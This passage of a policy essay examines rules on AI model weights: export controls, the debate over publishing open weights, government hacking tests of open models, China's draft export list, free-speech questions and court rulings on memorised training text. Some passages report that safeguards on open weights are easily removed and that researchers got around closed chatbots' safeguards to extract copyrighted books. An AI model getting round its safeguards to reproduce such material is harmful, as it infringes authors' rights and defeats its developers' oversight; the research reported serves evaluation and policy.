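If the chips achieve half of that in practice, a data centre at the limit would take about eight and a half years to complete a training run of $10^{26}$ operations. It could repeat the pre-training of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in a little over four months. The rule therefore makes it hard to train the largest models on rented chips in one place, but training a smaller model that competes with them on many tasks remains feasible.

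Chip controls also do less to hinder someone who already has a finished model than someone who must train one. Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte file fits into the memory of about two dozen 80-gigabyte processors, far fewer than its training must have taken. Under the November rule, a Brazilian company generally needs a licence to receive advanced American chips, because Brazil is one of five countries where the bureau sees a high risk that chips will be passed on to others. But no entry on the control list now stops an American developer from sending its best model's weights to that company.

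The general rules on embargoed countries and forbidden recipients still apply to unpublished weights, and the bureau can still send letters naming particular models. This arrangement is worse than the Diffusion Rule for everyone except perhaps the bureau's officials, because as of December 2026 developers cannot know which model the next letter will name. The Diffusion Rule had its faults, but developers could calculate whether a model crossed its threshold and find out which recipients were exempt.

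### What export controls can do about published weights

Export controls can do very little about model weights once a developer has published them. The regulations exempt published technology. Licensing would also do little in practice, because it requires a seller to ask permission before each delivery, and people can get published weights from one another.

Export law also has limited reach over the large open-weight models described earlier, because it governs what leaves the United States and those models come from China and France. The Diffusion Rule covered some foreign weights trained on American chips, but not published ones, so posting Kimi K3's weights, as Moonshot AI did in July, would have put the model outside the rule.

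The government has more power before a model's weights are published. The Bureau of Industry and Security has long treated posting software online where foreigners can download it as an export, so it could try to stop an American developer from posting a particular model's weights by sending the developer a letter. The developer would object that the exemption for published technology allows it to publish, and would probably also raise free speech. The order would come in time if officials had tested the model and knew its release date, but the voluntary framework of June 2026 does not guarantee this.

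Export controls can also affect which models are trained. A Chinese laboratory with fewer advanced chips can train fewer large models, and it may publish its next one later or make it smaller. Any delay would give hospitals and software companies time to fix the flaws that such a model could find, which may be valuable. The length of the delay depends on how quickly developers learn to do more with less compute, and DeepSeek's results suggest that they are learning fast.

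## Publishing the weights: the dispute over open-weight models

Export controls cannot recall weights that anyone can download, so the decision that matters is the developer's earlier choice of whether to publish them. The EU reduces some duties for developers who publish smaller models, while the draft SAFE AI Act in the United States could discourage publication by making developers liable for what their models do.

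Publishing a model's weights moves control of the model from its developer to anyone who has a copy. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 assessment by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the benefits to users: they can run the model privately, without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their own work, and rely on a version that the developer cannot change or retire. But the developer also cannot monitor how they use the model, ban an abusive user or withdraw the model. It has no way to give hospitals this privacy without also giving it to criminals. People who have the weights can also remove the safeguards that training put into the model, often easily.

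Hardware still limits who can use the largest models. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that running one at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of machines. Most people who want such a model therefore rent space in a commercial data centre, which can take the model down in response to a legal request. The US telecommunications agency NTIA noted this advantage in 2024. It does not apply to models small enough to run on an office computer, and it is shrinking because developers keep fitting more ability into fewer parameters.

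### Marginal risk and the NTIA report

In a 2023 order, President Biden asked NTIA, part of the Commerce Department, whether the government should restrict open weights. The agency answered in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It judged publication by its marginal risk, meaning the risk that publishing the weights adds to what closed models and existing tools already create.

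Suppose 1,000 people a year try to break into the computers of small clinics, and 10 succeed using search engines and ordinary hacking tools. Closed chatbots raise the number to 14 because their safeguards sometimes fail. A developer then publishes the weights of a capable model, and the number rises to 17. The marginal risk of publication is 3 break-ins a year, and blaming the open model for all 17 would overstate its effect nearly sixfold.

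The result depends on how well other companies guard their closed models. If their safeguards had been perfect, only 10 break-ins would have succeeded before publication, and the same open model would have added 7. So the marginal risk of a developer's model can more than double because a competitor improved its filters.

NTIA found that people were already using open image models to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. It had much less evidence of the dangers that worried the White House most, such as help with weapons. The agency concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions at that time, but it did not rule out future ones.

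NTIA (2024) therefore advised the government to monitor actively for new risks but not restrict the weights of the systems then available. According to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the monitoring would include research on high-risk models and, if appropriate, mandatory audits and disclosures. These would have applied to closed models too, which makes sense because officials cannot measure a marginal risk without knowing what the closed models can do.

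This was reasonable advice in 2024, but the test has a weakness that grows with each release. A developer compares its model with what people can already get, including the previous open model. Suppose each new open model lets attackers succeed 5% more often than the last. Every developer could truthfully claim to have added little, but after ten releases, attackers would succeed 63% more often. The AI Diffusion Rule and the EU's Code of Practice have the same weakness, because both relax their security rules for closed models that are weaker than the best published one.

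NTIA's advice not to restrict weights has lasted better than its advice about monitoring. No federal rule restricts publication itself, but the reporting duties that would have given officials advance information ended when the 2023 order did. Governments now learn a good deal by testing models themselves. AISI, for example, planned to test Kimi K3 once Moonshot AI had published the weights. Officials can use a test at that point to warn hospitals and banks about what to expect, but it is too late to affect whether the model is released.

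### A gap of four to seven months

AISI's July assessment covered two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For each, the institute looked for a closed model with similar results on its hacking tests and counted the months between the two releases. The closed models in the comparison included Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

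| Test | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Simulated network | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The 70 short tasks each tested a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. A data analyst could do some of them, while others usually require more than ten years' experience. The models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the closed models at every level of difficulty, although only eight tasks were at the hardest level.

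The simulated network was a more realistic test. It had about 20 machines, and a complete attack required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model that got stuck lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan.

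AISI reports that leading open models trail the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro lagged further on the simulated network, where it did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not among the best at hacking even when it was new.

The gap also depends on when companies release their closed models. If Anthropic and OpenAI had held back their February models until April, the gap on the short tasks would have been two months, with no change in what GLM-5.2 could do. AISI earlier reported a gap of four to eight months using other organisations' data, but that figure measured general performance, so it does not show a trend in hacking ability. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* puts the performance difference at about 15%, which is even harder to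 convert into time for defenders to prepare.

The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model that finished all 32 steps might still fail against a well-defended bank. But AISI did not try hard to get the best performance out of the open models, so a determined attacker might get more from them than the tests showed. The tests covered only hacking and did not measure what the models can do in biology.

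Price also matters. At the developers' list prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An attacker could run the DeepSeek model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds, but an attacker with thousands of poorly protected targets to choose from may not need it to succeed often.

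In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. If open models stayed four to seven months behind closed ones, an open model would reach the same ability between August and November. AISI declined to make that prediction, because the models it had compared predated the jump and nobody knew whether open developers could repeat it. The defenders who most need the warning should probably plan for the early date anyway, since preparing too soon would harm them much less than being unprepared.

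### Safeguards built to survive fine-tuning

Publishing weights would be much less worrying if safeguards survived other people's changes to the parameters. The safeguards in current models mostly do not, and they hardly slowed AISI's testers down. Training a model to refuse harmful requests leaves the dangerous knowledge in the parameters and only makes the model less likely to use it.

Researchers have had better results by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still lacked the knowledge after further training on up to 300 million tokens of such material. Their resistance to this training was more than ten times that achieved by earlier methods, and they were no worse at unrelated tasks. However,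 the models could still use dangerous information supplied with a question, so the safeguard is weaker for a model connected to a search engine.

An amateur would struggle to collect 300 million tokens, but a government could do it easily. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 150,000 times as many. The method also suits some dangers better than others. Most customers will never notice that a model has little knowledge of pathogens, but a model with no knowledge of software flaws cannot help anyone repair them. Hacking ability is closely tied to ordinary programming ability, so I doubt a developer could filter out hacking and still sell a model that programs well.

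In July 2026 Anthropic called its recent work with the company AE Studio on modular training another promising way to make open-weight models safer. If methods like these work on large models, they would weaken the case for restricting publication, at least for biology. A legislature could encourage them by having officials test a model after a serious attempt to undo its safeguards, because only safeguards that survive such an attempt will protect anyone once the weights are public.

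### The July letter

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other American technology companies published an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open models. Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*, reports that the letter came amid growing speculation that the Trump administration would impose restrictions. By August, about 270 companies and organisations had signed the version in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories include OpenAI and Google, which sell access to closed models, but not Anthropic.

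Many signatories would profit from open models. Nvidia sells the processors that run them, cloud companies rent out those processors, and start-ups avoid paying for closed models. Their economic arguments are still good. A small manufacturer can use a cheap specialised model for a routine task and pay for a leading model only when it needs one. It can also change suppliers without losing the work it put into adapting the model. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* goes further and calls policies that impede open-weight developers the greatest potential threat to America's lead in AI.

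The security argument is more doubtful. The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outsiders can find and fix weaknesses in an open model, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They compare open models to open-source software, which supports most of the internet and is safer because many people have inspected it.

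The comparison with open-source software fails once someone finds a flaw. Users of an open-source program want the version that volunteers have repaired, so they install it. If researchers find that an open-weight model will help with an attack, the developer can publish a safer version, but the attacker will keep the old one.

Whether defenders gain more than attackers also varies by subject. A software company can run the same model as the attackers, find the flaw first and release a fix within days. In biology, defence may take much longer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the company's reply to the letter that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. The letter does not address biology.

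Amodei also rejected a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models, which some US officials were considering, according to reports he cited. He argued that people planning cyberattacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so the ban would protect companies like his from competition without making anyone safer. He preferred to keep powerful chips out of China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

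The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". If that means harms that have already happened, the protections will come too late for a model whose weights have been published. If a failed test counts as a demonstration, the signatories and Amodei want something quite similar. But a uniform test would burden open-weight developers more, because the developer of a closed model that fails can add a filter or closer monitoring and then sell it, while neither remedy is available for published weights. Anthropic sells closed models, so it stands to gain from such a rule, even if the rule is right.

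Some researchers favor gradual release over a choice between open and closed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiered release, along with investment in technical safeguards and in preparing society for misuse. A developer might first offer access through its own servers, then give the weights to approved researchers, and publish them only if no serious danger appears. Publishing the weights last makes sense because it is the only step that cannot be reversed.

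The middle step of a tiered release, sharing the weights with researchers, can easily fail, as Meta found when LLaMA leaked after it gave researchers access. A company that wants the benefits of tiered release would have to let researchers study the weights on machines it controls. This would be less convenient for the researchers, but the weights would be much harder to leak.

### China's draft controls and the two-trillion-parameter line

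U.S. restrictions would have a limited effect if Chinese companies kept publishing weights, and China's government has not settled its policy. In July 2026 the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), which cites Reuters. Nine days after Reuters revealed the talks, President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI at a conference in Shanghai.

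Webster warns against treating that line as a decision. Xi's next point in the speech was about security and control, and the Chinese government has long insisted on both development and security, even when they conflict. Open models have served China well so far. They brought its companies users and attention abroad when American chip controls made it hard for those companies to serve many customers from their own machines, and they undercut expensive American rivals.

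Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change this, because the authorities already monitor the Chinese internet closely. He finds it more plausible that they would crack down over a model that could seriously damage Chinese networks. British and American officials rated the leading Chinese models significantly behind in offensive hacking that summer, which may be why Beijing had not yet acted.

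On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those whose export China bans or restricts, and opened the proposal to public comment until 15 November (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理*, 2026). Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that one criterion is parameter count, and that the draft would restrict the export of models with more than two trillion parameters.

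This is a poor choice of threshold. If it refers to total parameters, it would cover a model the size of Kimi K3 but not one the size of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, although the two models reason about equally well. If it refers to active parameters, none of the large open-weight models of 2026 discussed earlier is close to it. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban the export of models trained on what the government classes as "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size. It would also ban the export of technology for generating malicious code with AI.

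Restriction does not mean that companies must stop publishing. The details come from the ministry's spokesperson, whom Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, quoted for the state news agency Xinhua:

| What a Chinese company wants to do with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Leave weights online that it has already published | No control |
| Publish new weights | Automatic licence |
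| Install the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Install the model locally abroad in other cases | Export licence |
| Let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface | No control |

Oddly, the draft, like the American Diffusion Rule, is stricter about installing a model for one foreign customer than about giving it to the whole world. It treats online use in the opposite way to the American letter to Anthropic in June, which cut off foreign users.

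Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement. They must provide details including the recipient, destination and expected price, but it is unclear how a company that publishes weights for free should fill in any of these. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster wrote in October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had nonetheless completed registration and obtained the right to publish and license their models abroad.

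People who follow Chinese policy disagree about whether China's models will stay open. Two weeks before the draft, Fedasiuk (2026) predicted in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft as a sign that Beijing's long support for open-weight models may be shifting. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), argues that Beijing is making clear that it can close off the supply but is not doing so.

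Thorbecke's view fits the text best. An automatic licence is easy to get, but a company still has to apply for it, so officials hear about a model before the public can download it. Officials could also stop granting the licences automatically without building a new system. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that in September China and the United States also set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. If both governments came to fear the same model, they would at least have a way to discuss holding it back.

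### Are model weights speech?

An American licensing rule, unlike China's, could be challenged under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government stops people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards. If weights are speech, requiring permission to post them looks like prior restraint. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

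The closest cases concern computer code. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption software, and it counted posting the software online as export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student in California, sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges agreed that his source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew that decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before a new ruling. A different appeal court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

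This reasoning does not apply well to weights. Bernstein wrote his program, and other mathematicians could read it to learn his method. Nobody writes a model's parameter values, and nobody can learn much by reading them. A court might therefore treat a weight file as a machine part, even though it consists of numbers.

A developer could reasonably reply that researchers do learn from weights, though they study them with software instead of reading them directly, as astronomers do with telescope data. The Supreme Court held in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about pharmacy sales records, that creating and sharing information counts as speech. Publishing weights is also one of the main ways AI researchers share their results. These arguments seem strongest when a university publishes a model for others to examine, and weakest when a company ships one as a finished product.

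A court that accepted this argument could still allow limits on publication. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), appeal judges agreed that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the law targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. A law of that kind must serve an important public interest and not burden much more speech than necessary. Courts apply a much stricter test to laws that restrict speech because of its content.

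The government's reasons would therefore matter a lot. A rule against models that repeat the Chinese government's opinions would probably fail in court because it targets ideas, whereas a rule against publishing models that can break into hospital networks targets what the weights do. Officials who wanted to restrict Chinese models would have to choose their stated reason carefully. If they cited hacking but left equally capable American models alone, a judge might doubt that hacking was the real reason.

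Moonshot AI, as a foreign company acting in Beijing, generally could not claim First Amendment rights, but its American users could. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask in writing before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. That decision protected the people receiving the material, so an American researcher who wanted to download Kimi K3 would have a similar argument if weights count as speech.

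### A licence that could survive either answer

Vagle proposes including First Amendment protections in any system for licensing model weights, whether or not courts eventually decide that weights are speech. Without those protections, a court could strike down the whole system in one unpredictable ruling, possibly just after a dangerous model appears.

The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. A censor must decide within a short, fixed time. To block a film, it must go to court and prove its case, and the court must rule promptly. Later decisions also require clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse permission just because they dislike the applicant.

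Under a law of this kind, a developer might have to submit its model to an agency 30 days before publishing the weights. The agency would test the model against published criteria, such as whether it can complete a certain kind of cyberattack without help. By the end of the 30 days, the agency would either approve publication or ask a judge to forbid it, and the judge would have another 30 days to decide. If the agency did nothing, the developer could publish.

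Existing American practice falls well short of this. The government did not have to prove anything to a judge to send Anthropic the export-control letter. The voluntary framework of June 2026 uses classified tests, so a developer could hardly contest the result if the government made the framework compulsory. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would need strict deadlines and a quick route to court if it applied to published weights.

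The protections are riskier for model weights than for films. A film board that misses its deadline can still stop later screenings of a film that perhaps should not have been shown, but if an AI agency misses its deadline, the weights are permanently public. Officials would know this and might go to court whenever they had doubts, which would make an exceptional step routine. Congress could reduce the pressure by letting testing begin before the model is finished.

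Thirty days should be enough for at least some tests. AISI's ten runs on the simulated network would cost about $850 in model fees for Opus 4.6, and the agency could run them all at once. Biological risks are harder to assess quickly, because the most informative experiments involve people working in a laboratory over weeks or months. A single deadline might therefore leave plenty of time to test a model's hacking ability but too little to assess its biological risks.

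A licence would not delay Chinese models even if it survived every challenge. Those models include GLM-5.2, which had the smallest gap in AISI's tests.

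## Whether the parameter values contain the training data: copyright and data protection rulings

Copyright and data protection cases often depend on what a model's weights contain, whereas a court can decide whether publishing the weights is speech without settling that question. If a model's parameters contain a song, anyone who copies the weight file may be copying the song too. If they contain facts about a person, that person may have a right to see those facts and have them corrected or deleted.

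Most training passages leave only a slight trace in the parameter values, mixed with the traces of millions of others, but some leave much more. A model has memorised training text or images when its parameter values store them so that it can reproduce them. Nobody can find a memorised passage by reading the values, so researchers look for it in the model's output.

### Measuring how much of a book a model has memorised

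The standard test takes 100 tokens from the training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculated the probability of that exact continuation, which is the product of the probabilities the model gives to the 50 tokens:

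$$p = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_{50}$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 90% has about a 0.5% chance of producing all 50 tokens. At 50% per token, the chance is below one in a quadrillion. The researchers set a strict standard, counting a passage as extracted only if its probability was at least 0.1%, or one in 1,000 attempts. They also tested Meta's Llama models on a novel published after the models' training data ended. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, every passage had a probability below one in a quadrillion.

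They ran the test on 14 open-weight models and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for training. For each book, they moved the 100-token window forward ten characters at a time, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They then calculated the share of the book's text that fell inside at least one extractable continuation. The results below are for two books and three models trained on Books3. Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, was one of the authors who sued Meta.

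| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, at 1% probability or more | Same book, at 50% or more | *Sandman Slim*, at 1% or more | Same book, at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1, 65 billion | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

An average over the whole collection hides this variation. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. From the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it generated a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book. The researchers intervened only to supply the next chapter heading whenever the output would otherwise have ended.

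Companies that sell access to closed models add safeguards against this kind of copying, with mixed success. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered 95.8% of the same book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They had to get around the safeguards of the Claude and GPT models but not those of the other two. Each figure comes from a single run with its own settings, so they can't be used to rank the companies. Most of the team's attempts on other books recovered 10% or less.

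### Why models memorise some texts and not others

Whether a model memorises a passage seems to depend most on how often the passage is repeated in the training data. The seven largest models in the 2025 study, from several companies, had all memorised the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which contain famous lines that many websites quote. Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books, reproduced passages from the Bible and from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama when they appeared as quotations in one of the test books. A plaintiff who gets a model to reproduce a well-known paragraph has therefore not shown that its developer trained it on the book.

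Larger models generally memorise more, but companies' training choices also have a large effect. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorised about 4% and 6%. Meta's newer Llama models memorised more than older ones of similar size. Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from the training text.

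The number of parameters also limits the total. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that models of the GPT type can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. For a model with 70 billion parameters, this gives

$$70 \times 10^9 \times 3.6 \text{ bits} \approx 31.5 \text{ gigabytes}$$

Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or some 60 terabytes of text. The model could have stored at most about 31.5 gigabytes of this word for word, which is about 1/1,900 of the total but enough for about 60,000 novels of half a megabyte each. The estimate is rough, because Morris and colleagues worked with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Still, it shows that both sides in copyright cases exaggerate. A model cannot contain a copy of everything its developer trained it on, as some plaintiffs suggest it does, but it has plenty of room for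 particular works.

### When a matching passage proves memorisation

A model can also produce a short passage from a book by chance, because good models are good at predicting ordinary English. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, addressed this by comparing each suspect passage with similar passages that the model cannot have seen, such as Wikipedia articles written after its training. If $N$ unseen passages serve as the comparison and $k$ of them score at least as high as the suspect, the test calculates

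$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + k}{N + 1}$$

If four of 999 unseen passages score as high, the result is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. A low figure makes ordinary predictability an unlikely explanation.

Short matches often fail this test. The open model OLMo 2 reproduced ten-token continuations from unseen Wikipedia articles about 24% as often as from articles in its training data, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was false. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the usual minimum for a valid claim as 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper wrote the note because people planning lawsuits wanted to cite a study that had counted matches of only five words.

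The same comparison also reveals memorisation that no user would ever encounter. For Llama 3.1 70B, a 50-token passage could have a probability as low as one in $10^{21}$, and for some books one in $10^{27}$, and still be too likely for the predictability of its text to explain. Such a passage is in the parameters, but even at a billion attempts per second, a user would need more than 30,000 years on average to generate the more likely of these. Whether this memorisation matters legally depends on whether the legal test is what the parameters contain or what people can get out of them.

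### GEMA v OpenAI

The Regional Court of Munich I addressed the question on 11 November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, had sued two OpenAI companies over lyrics by nine well-known authors. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple questions, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT* (Klos, 2025) reports that nobody disputed that OpenAI had used the lyrics in training. The parties disagreed about whether the models still contained them. OpenAI argued that its parameters reflect what a model has learned from all its training data and do not store particular texts.

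The judges compared the lyrics with ChatGPT's answers and found the matches too long and complex to be coincidences. They concluded that GPT-4 and GPT-4o "reproducibly contained" the lyrics, according to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the judges also noted that the probabilities of the memorised tokens were often close to 100%. This is strong evidence because a model would produce a 200-token lyric perfectly in about 13% of attempts at 99% per token, but practically never at 50%.

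EU copyright law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", so the court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many parameters. According to the law firm CMS, it was enough that the model could produce something recognisable as the lyrics in response to a question. Similarly, a compressed music file is a copy of a song, even though people cannot read it, because a player can turn it back into music.

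OpenAI also relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works they can lawfully access to analyse them. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, explains that the court applied the exception to the copies made while assembling the training data but not to training the model. The distinction makes sense for memorised works. A researcher who copies 10,000 songs to count their rhymes needs the copies only until the counting is done, but a model that has memorised a song still contains it after training. The distinction is less convincing for the great majority of training texts, which the model does not memorise.

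The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on computers in Germany, to disclose information about how it used them, and to pay damages. It dismissed a claim that ChatGPT had harmed the authors' reputations by attributing altered lyrics to them. The order did not necessarily require OpenAI to retrain its models, because the company could run them on servers outside Germany and block the lyrics in answers to German users.

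### Getty Images v Stability AI

A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached an apparently opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, an image generator from the British company Stability AI. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, complained that Stability had used millions of its pictures for training. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that any training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim about the images Stable Diffusion produced, after Stability blocked the prompts in question.

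Getty still had a claim about the finished model. Under British law, a company can infringe copyright by importing or distributing an "article" that is an "infringing copy", including one made abroad if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the weights were such an article because Stability had copied photographs to train the model. The judgment, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (Smith, 2025), records that Getty did not claim that the weights stored copies of its photographs.

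The technical evidence made that claim difficult anyway. One expert concluded that the weights could not store all the training images, because they took up 3.44 gigabytes and a data set used in training took up about 220 terabytes. That is correct, but the weights could still store some of the images, since 3.44 gigabytes has room for more than 30,000 compressed photographs at 100 kilobytes each. Experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical copies of some training images, mainly because of repetition in the training data. But nobody showed that it had memorised any of the photographs at issue.

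Smith agreed with Getty that an "article" does not have to be a physical object, so an electronic file stored in the cloud can be an infringing copy. But Smith held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy at some point, even if only briefly. In an earlier case, a court had held that a games console's memory chip was an infringing copy for the fraction of a second that it held part of a pirated game. Stable Diffusion's weights had never held a copy of Getty's photographs, so they could not be an infringing copy, even though Stability had made copies elsewhere to train them.

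### Do the two judgments conflict?

The courts disagreed mostly because they had different evidence. GEMA showed that particular models reproduced particular lyrics, while Getty conceded that the weights contained no copies of its photographs. British law counts storing a work "in any medium by electronic means" as copying. If a photographer proved that Stable Diffusion could reproduce one of their photographs almost exactly, a British court could apply Smith's own test and find that the weights contained a copy.

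Some of Smith's wording is harder to reconcile with the Munich judgment. Smith called the weights "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt", and a developer could cite that phrase in any later case. But a memorised song is also a very specific learned pattern. Smith's description fits the evidence about Getty's photographs better than it fits models in general.

Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in a later ruling in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. A victory for Getty would affect developers more than the Munich judgment does. A developer can respond to the Munich judgment by preventing memorisation, but if making copies during training is enough to make the weights an infringing copy, even a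 model that has memorised nothing could be unlawful to distribute in the United Kingdom.

OpenAI appealed the Munich judgment. The Munich judges had seen no need to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, according to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* (2025), so the first generative AI case to reach that court came from Hungary. The claimant, Like Company, runs Hungarian news sites and says Google used its articles to train Gemini and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers.

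On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the court to refuse to answer the questions about training. Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) gives two reasons: nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on the articles, and the publishers' right at issue covers only online use, which does not include training. In case the judges disagree, Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, also considered the training questions and took the view that training involves reproducing protected works. The judges do not have to follow his advice. If they follow the main recommendation, Europe will still lack a binding answer on whether a trained model contains copies.

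### What a copy in the weights would mean for open models

If weights contain a copy of a book, publishing them distributes the book. In their 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues assumed a million downloads of Llama 3.1 70B, which could amount to a million unlawful copies of *Harry Potter*. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work infringed, however many copies there are, so a model that had memorised 1,000 books could cost its developer $150 million. A court could also order the developer to destroy the model, as courts have done with pirated DVDs.

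In 2025 two American courts held that training a language model can be fair use, an exception to copyright that allows certain uses without the owner's permission. Ahmed and colleagues note that the plaintiffs in those cases had no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their books. Stronger evidence of memorisation could help a later plaintiff, but it would hinder class actions, because writers whose books a model barely memorised would not have the same claims as writers whose books it memorised almost entirely.

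The 2025 study argues that there is no good policy reason for copyright law to treat open models more harshly than closed ones. But a company that publishes a model's weights loses the ability to block memorised text in the model's answers. A fairer rule would consider whether the developer took reasonable steps to prevent memorisation, such as removing duplicate books, because any developer can do this before training.

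### Does a model store personal data?

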